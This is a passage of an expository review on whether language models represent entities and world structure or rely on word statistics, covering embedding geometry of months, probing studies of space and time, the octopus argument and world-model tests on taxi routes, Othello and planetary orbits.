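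The strongest patterns in this table are its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector assigns a number to every word, and multiplying it by the table multiplies each of those numbers by the same factor, the eigenvalue. Each dimension of the embedding corresponds to one eigenvector, and a word's coordinate in that dimension is its number in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value.

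### Why the seasons form a circle

Suppose the association scores for the four seasons are 1.0 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 0.5 & 0.1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.0 & 0.5 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 & 1.0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.1 & 0.5 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its four eigenvectors are simple enough to check by hand.

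| Pattern over winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue | Size of the coordinates it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 2.1 | 0.72 for every season |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.67 for winter and summer |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.67 for spring and autumn |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.16 for every season |

The pattern with eigenvalue 2.1 gives all the seasons the same coordinate, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.9 place the seasons at four evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order: winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). The weakest pattern raises winter and summer a little and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

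The seasons form a circle because the two eigenvalues are equal. They are equal because the scores depend only on the gap between seasons, so moving every season along by one place leaves the table unchanged. That move turns one of the two patterns into the other, so the table must stretch both by the same amount. If only the score between winter and summer changed, from 0.1 to 0.3, the eigenvalues would be 0.7 and 0.9 and the circle would become an ellipse.

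The symmetry doesn't guarantee that the circle would be noticeable, though. If neighbouring seasons scored 0.1 and opposite ones 0.5, the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.3 and the circular pair only 0.5. The embedding would then most visibly separate winter and summer from spring and autumn. The circle dominates in the first table because neighbouring seasons score higher than opposite ones.

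For $n$ words evenly spaced around a cycle, Karkada and colleagues prove that the vectors consist of sine and cosine waves:

$$w_i = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}\,\big[\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos(k_1x_i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin(k_1x_i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos(k_2x_i),\ \dots\big].$$

Here $x_i$ is the word's position in the cycle, $k_1$ is the frequency of a wave that oscillates once around the cycle, and the later frequencies are multiples of it. When association falls off steadily with distance, the lowest-frequency waves have the largest eigenvalues.

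### Months, years and maps

Real text comes close to this ideal. In 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the association between two months falls roughly exponentially with the number of months separating them, with December and January counted as neighbors. Embeddings built from these statistics place the months on a circle, and so do the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. "May" is out of place in the embeddings because it is also a verb. It is also out of place in Gemma when the prompt is the word alone, but the distortion fades over the layers when the prompt is "The month of the year is May".

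Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them, with the faster waves appearing as ripples along it. The embeddings follow this curve except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that the association between two of them no longer depends only on the gap between them. The geometry bends just where the counts do, which is good evidence for the theory. Gemma's activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are also similar, but that similarity arises because the model processes years digit by digit and is unrelated to time.

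Maps are the two-dimensional case. Karkada and colleagues compared how word embeddings and Gemma represent the 48 contiguous US states with an idealised table in which the association between states depends only on distance. The strongest patterns in all three vary slowly across the country. The match is qualitative, because the states don't sit on a regular grid and the team chose the table's parameters by eye. They also left out Gemma's first pattern, which mostly picked out states with two-token names, such as New York.

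The same theory explains why a linear probe can recover a date or a latitude. A coordinate increases linearly across the timeline or the map, and a sum of waves of increasing frequency can approximate that increase. With $r$ waves, the squared error of the best linear probe is at most proportional to $r^{-1/D}$ when $r$ is large, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. Halving this bound takes twice as many waves for years ($D=1$) and four times as many for latitude and longitude ($D=2$).

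*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reported the result that most needed explaining. Gurnee and Tegmark passed the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures, artworks and headlines through the base Llama 2 models and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name. On names not used to train the probes, those for the largest model explained 91 percent of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world and 84 percent of the variance in years of death, but only 36 percent of the variance in coordinates within New York City. More flexible, nonlinear probes did little better. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that their evidence favoured the view that language models learn more coherent, grounded representations rather than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

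Gurnee and Tegmark also considered that the map might be in the probe rather than the model. If a model had one feature per country, a probe could learn a latitude for each country. To test this, they held out whole countries from the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random guesses would give 0.5. For the largest model, the average share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe had seen no places from the same country. The probes tended to get the direction of an unseen country right but not its position, and they called this only weak evidence against the country-by-country explanation.

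### How much of the map do plain word counts give?

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the missing comparison by repeating the probing on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures with fixed word vectors in place of the model's activations. For names with several words, he averaged the words' vectors. He also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, trained on the words around links to the article and on the articles it links with. The table shows the results for items that have such an article vector. $R^2$ is the share of variance explained, and the errors are medians.

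| Representation | Places: $R^2$ for latitude / longitude | Places: error | Year of death: $R^2$ | Year of death: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
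| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

A probe on word vectors can use any vocabulary that varies with geography, even words that don't specify a longitude. Names of places farther east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places farther west have vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue".

Barenholtz argues that the language models' remaining advantage comes mostly from sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. Knowing each place's country alone would give an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude, so a high score is little evidence that a model represents where places are within a country. When he held out a whole continent at a time, every representation predicted the coordinates worse than guessing their average would.

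This is a serious problem for the claim that probe accuracy shows a world model. But the same results also show that the language models' activations carry information the simple vectors lack. Pythia's $R^2$ on places is no better than that of the article vectors, yet its typical error is half as large. And when Barenholtz subtracted everything in Llama's activations that country membership could predict, a new probe still ordered places by latitude within their countries, with a correlation of 0.55 between predicted and true positions. When he also subtracted what the GloVe vectors carry, the correlation fell only to 0.46. He points out that richer word statistics might account for the rest.

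*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses the same data but fits several smooth functions of a work's release date to activations of Llama 2-7b, rather than looking for one direction that represents time. It finds a curve for time and a corresponding surface for places in the United States, which is roughly what Karkada and colleagues would predict if Llama's geometry comes from the counts.

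The model also seems to use some of this structure. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama 2-7b whose activity follows the release dates of songs, films and books. When they held the neuron at different values while the model completed sentences of the form "was written in 19", the model's predictions for the decade changed. Word vectors can't be compared on this test because they make no predictions on their own. The result doesn't refute the view that word statistics already contain the structure, because a network could use a timeline that it got by compressing those statistics.

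### When the months never meet

If the circle of months came only from how often months appear together, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting all the scores between months in the table to zero, as if the months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts. They left the other entries alone and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. They also left out "May" because of its other meaning. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The paper's abstract describes the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but that would have changed other entries too, since a sentence about skiing in December and January also counts towards "ski". Chiang and colleagues did delete sentences in an earlier study of analogies such as king and queen, and the analogies still held.

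The circle of months remains because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often with August. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

Karkada and colleagues explain this with a latent variable, the time of year $t$. Each word $i$ has a favourite time $t_i$ and becomes more likely near it:

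$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and falls away on both sides. If words occur independently of one another once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big).$$

The function $K$ depends only on the gap between the two favourite times. The symmetry that was an assumption of the theory therefore follows from the latent variable, for "ski" and "beach" as much as for January and July. With 1,200 seasonal words, the table of their associations has 1.44 million entries, of which only 144, or one in ten thousand, are between months. The eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the effect of changing those 144 entries stays bounded. When there are many seasonal words, changing those entries therefore hardly changes the leading patterns, as long as the embedding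 keeps only a fixed number of them.

This proof fits poorly with the claim that word statistics are all we need. It starts from a latent variable, the time of year, and the argument that prediction requires tracking entities also starts from a latent variable. Both sides have to explain the pattern in the counts by the fact that people write differently about winter and summer. The experiment makes this especially clear, because the calendar structure remains even after the direct record of which months occur together is removed.

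But the proof gives the rival view less support than it may seem to. The latent variable is part of an explanation of the text, and factorising the table doesn't require inferring the season of any particular passage. The latent variable also doesn't have to be a fact about the physical world. A 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh, which Gurnee and Tegmark cite, reports that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth, a fictional place that Tolkien described consistently.

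Testing models on texts where the season doesn't match the month's usual associations would separate the two views. A static vector for "December" has the same link to skiing in every sentence. In a passage about December in Sydney, a model should predict the beach instead, which requires combining the month with the city. Transformers can combine words this way, as Gemma does when its prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory, derived for word embeddings, doesn't explain how language models adapt to context.

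### Chords and stars

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the result from shifting the calendar by a month to any finite group, meaning a finite set of transformations that can be combined and undone, and to continuous groups such as the rotations of a sphere. If a group of transformations can rearrange a family of words without changing their association scores, the group determines the waves that make up the embedding, and only the strength of each wave depends on the corpus.

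They tested this on the 24 major and minor triads in 371 Bach chorales. The transformations move every chord up or down by the same interval, or swap major and minor chords by inversion. A symmetric table for 24 chords has 300 independent entries. Requiring the table to stay the same under these transformations leaves 19, which account for 82 percent of the variation in how the chords co-occur. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles of major and minor chords, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. Embeddings of the Bach chords closely match the predicted positions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

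In the other new case, Berdnikov and Liokumovich found in 2026 that several large language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere when asked about closeness in the sky. Storan and colleagues predicted that the activations would also contain the sphere's higher-frequency waves, and found them in the expected order in five of seven models. They then looked for the sphere in plain word counts and found no sign of it in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. But in four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 words, embeddings built from the word counts had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with the objects' true positions, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the objects and 0.92 for the activations of the language model Mistral Large 2.

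The chorales are stronger evidence than the astronomy guides, because Storan and colleagues picked the four guides out of 24 books for having counts that tracked positions in the sky, so some resemblance was expected. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would close the gap with Mistral, and a large training corpus could well contain that much. However, such a corpus also contains plenty of text in which "Leo" and "Mercury" have nothing to do with the sky. The researchers who found the sphere had asked the models about the sky, and a fixed table of counts cannot respond to a question.

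### From word pairs to next tokens

The theorems so far concern word embeddings, which learn from pairs of nearby words. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analyse next-token training. They start with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They subtract each column's average and call the result the data-sparsity matrix. Under their assumptions, the word and context vectors come to approximate the factors of this matrix, even though training never constructs it.

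A cut-down version of their main example has four words and four contexts of the form "The organism that … is". "Moves around" can lead to "dog" or "shark", "uses sunlight for food" to "apple" or "tulip", "stays warm-blooded" only to "dog" and "lives in water" only to "shark". With the column averages subtracted, the table is

$$\tilde S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 & 0.75 & -0.25 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 & -0.25 & 0.75 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 & -0.25 & -0.25 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 & -0.25 & -0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

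with rows for dog, shark, apple and tulip. It contains just two patterns. The stronger, with a singular value (the counterpart of an eigenvalue for tables like this) of 1.58, separates the animals from the plants. The other has a singular value of 1 and separates the dog from the shark. Nobody supplied the categories "animal" and "plant". Apple and tulip have identical rows, so they get identical vectors, which agrees with Dalla Riva's finding that a predictor can merge whatever the text never distinguishes.

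Models also learn stronger patterns earlier in training. For a simplified squared loss, the time to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its singular value, so telling dogs from sharks would take 1.58 times as long as telling animals from plants. Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the same order in a two-layer transformer trained with the ordinary loss on the full version of the example. It had learned the broad categories by pass 20 through the data and learned finer ones, such as living in water, between passes 40 and 200.

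The assumptions are demanding. The network must be able to assign any vector to any context, it must have at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, and training must run almost indefinitely. Real models usually have far fewer dimensions than words. Long contexts are also a problem. Most passages of more than a few words occur only once in a corpus, so a column for such a passage would contain a single 1, and the table would relate it to other passages only through its next word. Language models do well on new passages because they treat them as similar to old ones, and an account that lets every context have its own vector doesn't explain how they do this. On small samples of real text, the method recovered mostly grammatical categories, such as past-tense verbs, though Zhao and Thrampoulidis found more meaningful ones in the word vectors of GPT-2.

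### Similar company is not the same individual

The theory describes how the members of a family, such as months, years, chords or stars, are positioned relative to one another. Storan and colleagues stress that many families of words have no such symmetry. Even where the symmetry exists, it explains why January lies next to February, but not why two names for the same thing should share a representation.

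Nearness in an embedding doesn't settle whether two expressions name the same thing, because the underlying word counts measure how similarly people use them. The names "Golden Gate Bridge" and "Brooklyn Bridge" appear near many of the same words (traffic, cables, engineers, tourists), so their vectors should be close. A nickname for the Golden Gate Bridge that appears mainly in local gossip might end up farther from "Golden Gate Bridge" than "Brooklyn Bridge" is.

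Translations are harder still, because an English word and its Japanese counterpart will usually never appear within the same window. Such pairs score −2, the lowest possible, in the table of Karkada and colleagues. The months show that two words don't need a direct link when other words link them indirectly, and numerals or names in Latin script might do this across languages. But the theory doesn't predict whether they do.

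Next-token tables can give some rephrasings the same vector. "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in" and "San Francisco's orange suspension bridge opened in" can both continue with "1937", and if they allow exactly the same continuations, their columns and vectors are identical. The Japanese version still gets a very different column because it continues in Japanese.

Wikipedia's editors had already linked different expressions to the same article, and Wikipedia2Vec learned one vector per article. The article vectors that did so well in Barenholtz's comparison therefore avoid the problem of identifying which entity a name refers to. A language model gets only the name and, as Barenholtz notes, has to infer the entity.

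## The case that predicting text yields patterns, not entities

Sceptics have two reasons for doubting that a language model infers the entity behind a name. One is that text alone can't connect a name to anything outside the text. The other is that a model may predict well by applying many rules that each cover a few situations, without any single internal state for the entity. Either reason could be right even if the other is wrong, though people often confuse them.

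### The octopus on the telegraph cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the best-known version of the argument about reference. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats what B often said in reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks A and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

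As a forecast of what models would be able to write, the bear example has aged badly. Bender and Koller tried it on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" A current assistant would give A sensible advice, because its training text includes a great deal about bears and sticks, while the octopus had only two people's messages. But the core of the argument doesn't depend on how good the replies are. It has three premises:

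1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between the expression and something outside language. Bender and Koller define it as a set of pairs, each consisting of an expression and a communicative intent that the expression can evoke. The intents are about things such as windows, people and bank accounts.
2. Training on text provides only the expressions and never the other half of a pair.
3. A learner can't work out such a relation from the expressions alone.

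The third premise is plausible because the same messages could be about a different fruit. The inhabitants of another pair of islands might call a different fruit "coconut" and use and describe it in exactly the same ways. An octopus there could intercept the same messages and end up in the same internal states, so nothing inside either octopus would make its "coconut" state about one fruit rather than the other.

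Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. They take a program's meaning to be the function that turns its inputs into outputs, which this model never observes. That assumption is weaker for real code, because programmers often write tests that state the correct output for a given input. Since the outputs are text, the corpus then includes some inputs together with their outputs, whereas descriptions of coconuts only relate words to other words. Bender and Koller cite Stevan Harnad's comparison with someone who speaks no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

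### Which premise to deny

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny the first premise. They object that the octopus test assumes that reference determines meaning, which they think comes largely from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates their view with "justice", "prime number" and "quark", none of which is directly grounded in perception. The concept of a prime number owes much of its meaning to its links with division and whole numbers, and text contains plenty of information about those. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell whether it has meanings, because its architecture, data and objective don't settle the question.

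A concept's role may itself include contact with the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that even inferentialism, which explains meaning through the inferences an expression allows, requires some interaction with the world. Part of the role of "cat" is that people apply it when they see a cat, and a model trained only on text can't do that. Piantadosi and Hill therefore have a good case for "prime number" but a weaker one for "cat" or "Golden Gate Bridge".

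Another reply keeps the first premise and disputes the third. People can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived them, because they belong to a community that already uses those words. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that the words of a model trained on a community's writing may refer to things in much the same way. The model wouldn't have to work out how words relate to things, because the community had already established that. In a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

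Even if the octopus argument is sound, the octopus could still enter the same internal state when A writes "coconut" and when A writes "the hairy brown thing that fell on my tent", but not when A writes about mangoes. It could use that state to predict B's replies. The state would then meet all the conditions for representing an entity. Bender and Koller allow that the octopus may discover that some words are roughly interchangeable. Their argument would show that the state isn't about coconuts, but it gives no reason to think the octopus has a separate state for each expression.

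Reference is also possible without a unified representation. Someone who has read about both Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens, but doesn't know they were the same man, can refer to him by either name while thinking of them as two people. Likewise, if models inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text, a model could refer to the Golden Gate Bridge in English and in Japanese even if nothing in the network connected the two names.

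### Good predictions from an incoherent map

The argument about local rules doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. It starts from the difference between perfect and almost perfect prediction. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) study this difference in worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They prove that if a model identifies exactly which next tokens are valid after every valid sequence, it generates exactly the sequences the world allows. But a model can be very nearly right at every step without having recovered any of the world's structure.

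"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A model that ignores the board and gives each column a probability of one in seven makes no mistakes until a column fills. If the grid has 1,000 rows, the model predicts a valid move for more than 99 percent of board positions. Two boards with different numbers of discs may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so checking only the next move rarely reveals that the model doesn't distinguish them.

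Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations in two ways. The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are valid after only one of them. For an entity such as a bridge, similar tests would check whether a model treats two descriptions of the same bridge alike and whether it distinguishes that bridge from others.

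They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some from random walks. All of them did extremely well by the usual measures. Almost every predicted turn was valid, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection at least 91 percent of the time. The table shows how they did on the stricter tests, along with two Othello models from Li, Hopkins and colleagues. A perfect model would score 1 in every column. Distinction precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are correct, and distinction recall is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that the model finds.

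| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic Othello games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The failures had practical consequences. The shortest-route model produced valid routes 99 percent of the time, but this fell to 8 percent when the researchers gave each proposed turn a 10 percent chance of being replaced by a random valid one, even though a valid route always remained. The street map they drew from the random-walk model's routes included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional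 errors don't explain these features.

However, the low scores for shortest routes and championship games may be due as much to the data as to the models. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, so it would miss some of the continuations that the distinction test looks for. Strong Othello players also avoid many legal moves. The models trained on random walks and synthetic games had to predict a much wider range of legal moves, and they scored far higher with the same kind of objective.

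The random-walk model's compression score of 0.50 is harder to explain away, but it depends on the probability cutoff for accepting a token, which Vafa and colleagues set at 0.01. In a smaller check with a cutoff of 0.0001, the compression score was 0.79 and distinction recall was still 0.97. With a cutoff of one in a million, compression rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. No cutoff made the model perfect, though at 0.0001 it looks like a decent map with errors.

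They also gave seating puzzles to eight large language models. Each puzzle has three people and three seats, and two different sets of clues can leave the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, yet its compression score was only 0.21, and the best score, from Qwen 1.5 110B, was 0.53. The puzzles come closer to testing paraphrases than the taxi routes do. But a model failed a case if it judged even one of five further clues differently after the two sets. If a model got each judgement wrong independently 10 percent of the time, it would pass only about 37 percent of cases, even with no tendency to treat the two sets differently. The models are also all from 2024 or earlier.

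### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test what a pretrained model learns easily. When a learner has only a few examples, many rules fit them equally well, and its inductive bias is its tendency to pick some of those rules over others. If pretraining has taught a model to keep track of the Othello board, then a few examples of a new task that depends on the board should lead it to a rule based on the board. Their inductive bias probe works as follows:

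1. The researchers choose a world and define its states, such as the possible Othello boards.
2. They build 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset they assign every state a random label of 0 or 1, so that sequences leading to the same state always have the same label.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
4. They compare the copies' answers on new sequences. Sequences that lead to the same state should get the same answer, and those that lead to different states should often get different answers.

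If $\phi(x)$ is the state that sequence $x$ leads to and $\hat m_D(x)$ is the answer after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, the first of these properties is

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \,\big|\, \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big],$$

rescaled so that 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 is perfect. For quantities that vary continuously, such as the positions and velocities of planets, the probe compares how well the answer for one sequence predicts the answer for another.

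The main experiment was on planetary orbits. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that positions became tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its predictions on unseen systems explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance. But in the inductive bias probe, the model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar ones.

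They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives this as $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. To find out which law the model's predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. Three of the five didn't contain the distance. When they applied the same procedure to a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

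If the sun is much heavier than the planet, the planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force does, so one might object that an orbit can't reveal this force. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the model two force values from every test orbit, enough to determine the masses' contribution. They also repeated the experiment with two bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal both masses, and again obtained a nonsensical law.

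The Othello results are more mixed. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same answer to sequences that lead to the same board, about the same as an untrained transformer (0.71). It was worse than the untrained one at separating different boards (0.62 against 0.84). It was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves, as Rofin and colleagues' analysis of the training signal would suggest. But when the researchers trained both models to predict which colour had more discs, the pretrained one reached 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the other. Pretraining had therefore taught the model something useful about the board, even if the model didn't rely on the full board when it had few examples.

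Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their training data presumably mentioned Newton's law many times, but given an orbit and ten force values, they mostly predicted the remaining values poorly. However, the prompt didn't mention that the values were forces, so the models had to infer this.

### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, set out to find why the orbit model failed and made three changes. The first concerned the tokens. When training begins, the vectors for two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to discover which bins are close together. In the original model a linear probe on these vectors explained only 86 percent of the variance in position. In small experiments, the unexplained share of the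 variance followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. So doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues avoided the problem by using the coordinates themselves as inputs and training the network to minimise the squared error of the next position.

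That let small errors build up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The second change, adding random noise to the past positions during training, taught the network to cope with imperfect inputs. With the best amount of noise, predicting continuous positions was more accurate than predicting tokens.

These two changes weren't enough to give a precise representation of the force. When the network could use 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. This network had learned something like Kepler's description of an orbit as an ellipse. The third change was to restrict it to the last two positions. The probes then recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, while the ellipse fell to about 0.9. The reason is that for small time steps the motion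 approximately follows

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\, \frac{\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. With only two positions, the network can't reliably fit an ellipse, but it can make this calculation.

This mostly supports the view that prediction alone is not enough. The successful network no longer predicts tokens, and the researchers shortened its context because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two positions. In their results, longer contexts gave more accurate predictions, so choosing the network that predicts best would favour Kepler over Newton. They conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a model of the underlying mechanism.

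The test was also easier than the original. Every orbit had the same sun, with $GM = 1$, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' test, the suns varied in mass, and two positions wouldn't have been enough to work out a sun's pull. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues also relied on linear probes and didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so we don't know whether their network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

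But the Keplerian network supports the view that prediction leads to compact representations. An ellipse describes an orbit correctly and economically, without a collection of special cases. It is also a closer analogy to an entity in text than a Newtonian force is. The shape of an orbit stays the same while the positions change, and the network can infer it from whichever positions it has seen, much as a reader can work out which bridge an article is about from whichever facts come first. A researcher looking only for Newtonian forces could have missed this representation. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can test only for a world model specified in advance.

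### A bundle of rules as a kind of understanding

Large language models seem to use many partial rules at once. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59: one mechanism estimates the sum at around 92, while another computes the last digit, 5. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway favours sports in general, and another, triggered by the name, favours basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Even in Othello-GPT, a preliminary analysis found rules that apply only when a player has just moved to a particular square and the neighbouring squares are in a certain state. Critics call this a "bag of heuristics" and take it as evidence that the models lack understanding.

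Beckmann and Queloz accept the evidence but reject the conclusion. They argue that people prefer a few simple principles because they can't keep thousands of rules in mind. A network can apply thousands of rules at once, so a lack of simplicity needn't rule out understanding. On their account, a model can have concepts and know facts without having found the principle that unifies them. It may also contain such a principle alongside cruder rules that sometimes override it. In their clearest example of a principle, a small network first memorised sums on a 113-hour clock and then learned to compute them by rotating around circles. It learned the second method only when the researchers also penalised large weights, so training it to predict the answers wasn't enough.

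This middle position is a reasonable account of understanding, but it doesn't explain how the rules relate to entities. The rules could all use a single internal state for Michael Jordan, which would make the bundle compatible with a unified representation. Or one set of rules could apply to his name and another to "the most famous player of the Chicago Bulls". We can't tell which from the basketball example, because it uses only his name.

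### Observations that would divide the three views

The octopus argument concerns what internal states are about, so it yields no predictions here. The bundle-of-rules argument yields predictions that differ from those of the other two views on four kinds of observation.

| Observation | If prediction requires entities | If word statistics are enough | If models rely on local rules |
|---|---|---|---|
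| One cause behind many surface forms | Names and descriptions of a well-covered entity lead to the same state, and changing that state changes the answers for all of them | Expressions have similar states if people use them in similar contexts, even when they name different things | Different wordings trigger different rules, so an intervention that works for one often fails for another |
| Transfer of facts between languages | A model that learns a fact in one language can often use it in another | Transfer is strongest where shared words or mixed-language text connect the languages | Little transfer occurs beyond shared names and familiar translations |
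| Agreement with vision models | Text and image models arrange things similarly, and more so as they improve | They agree about as far as word counts happen to reflect what things look like | They agree on broad categories but not on particular entities |
| A different training objective | Similar representations appear whenever the objective requires the same distinctions | Similar representations appear whenever the objective compresses the same counts | The representations change with the task, because training fitted the rules to it |

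Some of these results are ambiguous without the right comparison. A text model and an image model could both place lions near tigers because both represent the same animals, or because people write about the two in similar ways. The agreement is evidence for entities over word statistics only if it exceeds what simple word vectors achieve with the same images. Similarly, a test of transfer between languages needs a fact that the model has seen in only one of them, since otherwise it may have learned the fact separately in each language.

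## Different phrasings of one entity: evidence from inside models

A transformer processes "Golden Gate Bridge" as several tokens, none of which identifies the bridge by itself. "Golden" could begin the name of a dog breed, and thousands of names end in "Bridge". The model has to combine the tokens to represent the bridge as one thing. Once it has, we can ask whether a nickname or a description of the bridge leads to the same internal state or triggers separate rules.

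### How a name becomes an entity

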